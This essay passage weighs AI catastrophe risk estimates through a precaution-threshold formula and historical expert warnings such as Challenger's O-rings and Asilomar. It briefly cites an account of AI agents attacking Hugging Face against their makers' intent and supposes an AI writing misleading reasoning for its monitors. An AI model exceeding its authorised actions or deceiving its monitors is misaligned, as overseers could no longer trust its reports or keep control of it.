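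On September 10, the models estimated a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Two weeks later, Harford reported less than 5% for 2050, while the institute had reported 6%, perhaps because the models' estimates had changed. When the institute told each model to assume that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted, the estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

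The models extrapolate by judgement and don't calculate the large risk from the small ones. They do rate disasters of every size on one scale, and they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI's enormous advantage over human forecasters is speed, which lets it base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, so most of that advantage disappears.

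Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he sees problems with conditional questions and questions about AI itself, which are the kinds that matter here. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at forecasts that begin with "if", and experts he spoke to thought the models still trailed the best superforecasters on them. Human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. The 0.47% estimate for 2030 could be too low for the same reason.

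### When a precaution pays

A decision may not need an accurate probability. In a discussion on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who studies AI risk recommends starting with the decision and working out at what probability it would change. Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, that the disaster would cause a loss *L*, and that the precaution removes a share *r* of the risk. If the probability of disaster without the precaution is *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. It is worth its cost when

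*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the precaution costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, the threshold probability for taking it is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. It saves 5 on average at a probability of 5% and 10 at 10%, so it is worth taking at either of AI Impacts' medians. At 0.01% it saves only 0.01, a hundredth of its cost, so the difference between 0.01% and 5% changes the decision. The sceptics and the worried group were roughly that far apart, and the "1 in X" experiment produced a much larger gap.

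The same rule shows when researchers' worry would change what an outsider wants done. In the worked example, their worry raised the outsider's estimate from 2.08% to 5.05%, but she was already above the threshold. The more sceptical outsider went from 0.2% to about 0.5% and stayed below it. Only somebody who started a little under 1% would cross it, though the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers.

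| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Loss | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% |

With a threshold of 10%, whether the probability is 5% or 15% determines whether the precaution is worthwhile. People who agree about the probability can still disagree about the precaution if they differ over how much it would help. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would make things worse. If they are right, *r* is negative and such restrictions are never worthwhile, however high the risk.

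Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about the last row of the table. Some people count everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss, which makes *L* so large that almost any probability is enough to justify a precaution. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss were unlimited, people following the rule would have to take every precaution against every imaginable danger, including precautions that work against each other. The rule is therefore useful only to people willing to put some limit on *L*.

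Most published estimates don't fit neatly into the formula either, because *p* should be the probability if nobody takes the precaution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this probability is easy to define for asteroids, which come whether or not anyone plans to deflect them. AI companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so it's unclear what "no precautions" would mean. A researcher who answers 5% may already be assuming that governments will act. If so, it would be a mistake to use the 5% to argue that they needn't act.

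### Acting on a range

Someone who refuses to give a single probability may still accept a range. The precaution is worth taking if the whole range is above the threshold and not worth taking if the whole range is below it, so neither case requires an exact figure. If the range runs from 0.01% to 5% and the threshold is 1%, the range doesn't settle whether to take the precaution.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a way to describe such a range. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the die's six sides, so your Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two figures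 is due to ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

An expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% could mean different things. She might have evidence worth 25% that it will happen and 75% that it won't, with nothing left unknown. Or she might have evidence worth 0.1% for it and 0.3% against it, and know nothing about the remaining 99.6%. Both give a ratio of one to three, and so a probability of 25%. In the first case, Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, well above the 1% threshold. In the second, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, with the threshold in between. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't. Khlaaf and Xing would have learned more from those two answers than from a single figure of 10%.

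A range of probabilities wouldn't tell a government what to do when the threshold for acting falls inside it. If the government always acted on the upper end, it would have to guard against almost every unfamiliar danger, since little evidence exists against any of them. If it always acted on the lower end, it would do nothing about a new danger until the evidence was in, which for extinction is too late. A common compromise is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. With a range of 0.01% to 5%, taking the precaution wastes at most 0.99, while refusing it could forgo a net gain of 4, so the government should take it. In this example, the compromise always gives the same answer as treating the middle of the range, about 2.5%, as the probability, so someone who rejects single numbers but follows this rule still acts on one.

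Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible. In the formula, a precaution's other benefits are subtracted from its cost. If a precaution costs 1 but also prevents 0.9 worth of ordinary fraud, its net cost is 0.1 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. If it prevents more than 1 worth of fraud, it is worth having whatever the probability of extinction. Better protection for power stations and banks may well meet that standard. A long halt to AI development almost certainly wouldn't, because it would also delay whatever good the technology might do, so people who want one have to argue about probabilities.

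## Earlier scientists and engineers who warned about their own work

Like AI researchers, some physicists, biologists and rocket engineers have warned that their own work could end in disaster, and most of their warnings are old enough for us to know what happened next. If such warnings had nearly always been right, an outsider could give AI researchers' warnings a higher likelihood ratio than the 4 in the worked example, and she should give them a lower one if the earlier warnings had nearly always been wrong.

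### Physicists and the atomic bomb

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the fear was that each fusion would release energy that caused more, until the reaction consumed the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, dismissed the idea at once. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton wanted all work on the bomb to stop if there was even the slightest chance of igniting the atmosphere.

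The physicists could test this with a calculation, because a fire spreads only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague named Marvin compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they didn't know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that made the fire more likely to spread. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at the most extreme temperatures, which no bomb then under consideration could produce. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called the argument complex and wanted better experiments.

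The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates their paper to April 1946, nine months after the first test, while Hackaday says they reported six months before it. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe recalled in 1991 that physicists already knew the atmosphere was safe when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test.

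So the man who raised the alarm also helped to show that it was false. Nobody can do the same for AI, because assuming the worst value for every unknown works only when people know which quantities matter. Even the bomb designers sometimes missed one, as in 1954, when their Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

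Other physicists on the project worried about what governments would do with the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent a secret report to the Secretary of War. In the *Franck Report* (1945), they disclaimed any authority on national or international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy couldn't protect America's lead, since foreign physicists knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium wouldn't work either, they argued, since a country as large as Russia was almost certain to have some. They thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had expected it to take as long as twenty.

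Franck's group wanted America to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it on Japan. But the committee advising the president had already decided on June 1 in favour of using it without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee confirmed its decision on June 21. The public could not read the report until 1946, and then only with some passages censored, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

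The group's best predictions were the ones closest to their own work. They also thought an arms race was likely to lead to nuclear war, and in 81 years it hasn't. They may have been wrong, or the world may have been lucky. AI builders' predictions could be just as uneven.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so altered strains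 might spread. The eleven signers acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

They knew the technique as well as anyone. Paul Berg had led the team that made the first such hybrid, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a method simple enough for other laboratories to copy. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg also knew what other scientists were planning, because they kept phoning him to ask for materials for "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they hadn't considered the dangers. The signers were asking for a halt to research that could make their careers, and David Baltimore set aside some of his own work on polio.

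Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. For the most dangerous experiments, laboratories needed airlocks, and staff had to shower before leaving. Some experiments had to use *E. coli* weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

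The feared diseases never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the people who had seen no risk at all were right, and that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. If each experiment has a probability *p* of causing an outbreak, the chance of getting through *N* of them safely is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

At an average risk of one in 100 million per experiment, the chance of surviving all 300 million experiments would be only 5%, so the average risk is probably lower. Survival is strong evidence here because people repeated the experiment so many times, which nobody can do with superintelligence.

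The rules might have prevented an outbreak, making the warning look false only because people listened to it. But the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, and laboratories did far more experiments with far fewer precautions. If containment had been preventing a serious outbreak, accidents should have followed. Specialists in infectious disease had also met in 1977 and agreed that nobody could turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic germ by inserting DNA. Most of the signers were biochemists and molecular biologists, who had the skills to alter a germ, but the infectious disease specialists were better able to judge whether it would spread, and they were less worried.

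Berg and his colleagues were sincere, knew their field, and spoke against their own interests, yet the danger they feared barely existed. A listener who took their sacrifice as proof of the danger would have been badly misled. Their recommendation was more defensible than their fear, because they asked only for a delay while nobody knew how large the risk was, and it lasted about seven months. The consequences for the scientists were worse than they had expected. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous", and James Watson, who had signed the letter, said scientists should be ashamed of the moratorium.

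### The space shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

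The engineers could learn from past flights. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA's officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He suggested that managers were either reassuring the government to protect their funding or really believed the figure. If they believed it, they would be at the bottom of MacKenzie's certainty trough.

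The engineers disagreed with each other too. For the main engines alone, those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The engines' builders gave the lowest of the three estimates, so the shuttle case was more complicated than builders worrying while managers were complacent.

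By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and managers treated this as evidence of safety. But 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening even if the engineers were right, and an almost 100% chance if the managers were right, so the record favoured the managers by a ratio of only about 1.3. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

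NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and also lost Columbia in 2003, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as probable if the risk was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000. The table compares these two risk estimates with later ones. Two of the later estimates come from studies for NASA described in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, and one was made in hindsight by Hamlin (2011) in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. The last column shows how many shuttles NASA would have expected to lose if the risk had never changed.

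| Source of the figure | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Updated study, by 1996 | 1 in 248 | 0.5 |
| Hamlin's estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 11 |
| What happened | 2 in 135 | 2 |

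Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents had exposed its causes. If the risk was about 1 in 12 per flight, even the worried engineers greatly underestimated it, and NASA had about a one-in-eight chance of completing the first 24 flights without such an accident. That estimate may be too high because it uses knowledge of both accidents.

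In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) used her results to estimate how much risk a careful assessment would have missed. They estimated that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what such an assessment would have predicted. A well-known study of American nuclear reactors had predicted one melted core in 20,000 years of operation, but the world's reactors had three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. Formal assessments leave out unexpected failures because they add up only the ones engineers can think of. But Benjamin and colleagues picked technologies with a history of accidents or near misses, which would exaggerate the usual error. AI researchers' estimates are also mostly overall judgements, which may already allow for surprises, so an outsider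 can't simply multiply them by five.

### The night before the launch

Besides their general estimate of 1 in 100, some of the engineers had a specific fear about the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rings and getting past them. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", according to the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*. Boisjoly recalled in his own account for the Online Ethics Center that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that few people saw it until he read it to the commission after the accident.

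The evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at the pad. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had left the worst soot between the rings. Boisjoly thought cold rubber would seal too slowly. Thiokol's engineers told NASA not to launch below 53°F, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. One NASA official said he was appalled. Someone fairly objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When people on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

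Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately with their engineers for about half an hour. One senior manager asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. He later told the commission that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that a flight was safe, but that evening he had felt obliged to prove it was unsafe: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail, because, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, five of them held on the day.

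Boisjoly was right even though he could not give a probability, which counts against dismissing a warning because it lacks a credible number. But he had photographs of soot where there shouldn't have been any, and he could explain how cold would make the leak worse. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the published account of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which records a system doing what its makers had not intended. It gives outsiders a reason to distrust the containment, as the soot gave engineers a reason to distrust the seals. However, the soot came from the kind of leak that later destroyed the shuttle, and nobody has traced a comparable path from a cheating agent to human extinction.

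### Flu viruses and a split among specialists

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know which mutations could make it spread more easily between people. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody would copy the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Both teams published their results.

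The argument resumed in 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples. One group of scientists called for limits on creating dangerous new viruses, and another replied that laboratories could do the work safely. That October the government paused funding for some of these experiments until December 2017.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated that his own experiments would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times as high. They based their estimate on the accident record of other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier argued that his laboratory's extra precautions made that record irrelevant.

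The people doing these experiments mostly defended them, and many of the critics worked in neighbouring fields. An outsider who trusted only those closest to the work would have sided with Fouchier, who also had his own research to protect. Events since then can't settle who was right. If ten laboratories had each run a 0.1% risk of causing a pandemic every year for ten years, there would have been a 90% chance of no pandemic. Even a pandemic might not settle it, since people still disagree about whether covid-19 came from a laboratory. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI couldn't resolve their disagreement for much the same reason.

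### Do experts usually worry less than the public?

People often assume that experts worry less than everyone else about new technology. If so, a field whose experts are alarmed is unusual, and their alarm should count for more. The best-known evidence for this assumption is from the psychologist Paul Slovic. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The public gave more weight to whether a danger was dreaded, unfamiliar or capable of killing many people at once.

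Experts weren't calmer about every risk, though, and ranked X-rays seventh, much higher than either of the other groups did. There were only 15 experts, including a lawyer, an economist and a geographer, so we can't tell from the ranking what people who build reactors think of them.

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing how experts and the public judge risks. They found little good evidence that the two groups judge risks differently or that experts are more accurate. Some studies hadn't established that their experts were experts on the risks in question. Others had compared groups that differed in more than expertise. Men tend to rate many risks lower than women do, for example, so a mostly male group of experts may give lower ratings for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

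In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues found that scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of molecules. They surveyed 363 leading American scientists and engineers in the field and about a thousand members of the public. The scientists expected more benefits, but about 30% of them were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15%. The public worried more about lost jobs and privacy. A year later, other researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, so the scientists' worry about health had some basis.

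The nanotechnologists worried more than the public about dangers that depend on how the materials behave, which they were well placed to understand. The London survey found that AI researchers, too, are more hopeful than the public overall. Rowe and Wright doubt that experts are normally calm, so an outsider shouldn't raise her likelihood ratio merely because researchers worry about a technology they work on.

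### What climate scientists can measure

Climate scientists also warn the public about a danger that few people can check for themselves, and they agree with each other far more than AI researchers do. Their agreement rests on measurements. Charles David Keeling began recording carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 420. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that the gas absorbs heat, and thermometers, ocean buoys and satellites all show warming. These instruments go wrong in different ways, so climate scientists are less likely to share one large error than a large group of people who have all read the same argument.

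Climate models have also made testable predictions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures scientists later observed. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were consistent after the team corrected for wrong guesses about emissions of carbon dioxide and other pollution. AI researchers have no similar record of tested predictions about loss of control. Their best-tested forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, which is more like predicting emissions than the warming they cause.

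The comparison only partly favours climate science. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but they agree much less about whether warming could bring down civilisation, and no model has been tested on that question. It is consistent to accept warnings about measured warming while doubting untested warnings about extinction from AI. But the evidence about the worst possible outcomes is weak in both fields.

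### Why remembered warnings mislead

Counting these cases wouldn't reliably show how often the worried experts were right, because whether people remember a warning depends partly on how it turned out. Suppose experts have given 1,000 serious warnings about their own work and 50 were correct. If people still remember 80% of the correct warnings and 4% of the others, they remember 40 correct warnings and 38 mistaken ones. Experts would seem to have been right about half the time, when they were right 5% of the time.

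Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets, became famous for warning before the Challenger disaster that cold could make their seals fail. Few people have heard that Rockwell, which built the shuttle, was also worried on the morning of the launch, because ice had formed on the launch pad. The commission that investigated the disaster criticised NASA for not understanding Rockwell's concern properly, but the ice didn't destroy the shuttle. Nobody has counted how many engineers objected before flights that then landed safely.

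False alarms can also become famous if they change how people behave. Hurlbut (2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" meeting in *Taking responsibility*, and people remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. A mistaken worry that biologists had quietly dropped would not be remembered this way. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the few cases here. They do show that sincere insiders can be badly wrong in either direction, and that outsiders did better when they could ask for a calculation, a failure record or a physical trace.

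None of these technologies could act by itself in the way people fear AI might. Bacteria and viruses can multiply without help, but they don't make plans, and a booster rocket has no goals. Boisjoly's success is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and the biologists' mistake is equally weak evidence that it is safe, since their fear faded partly because a weakened laboratory germ did badly outside the laboratory. The difference also affects how much a safety test can prove. An engineer who took apart a used booster could trust that the soot showed where gas had been, but someone reading an AI system's written reasoning can't trust it in the same way if the system can write a misleading version for its monitors.
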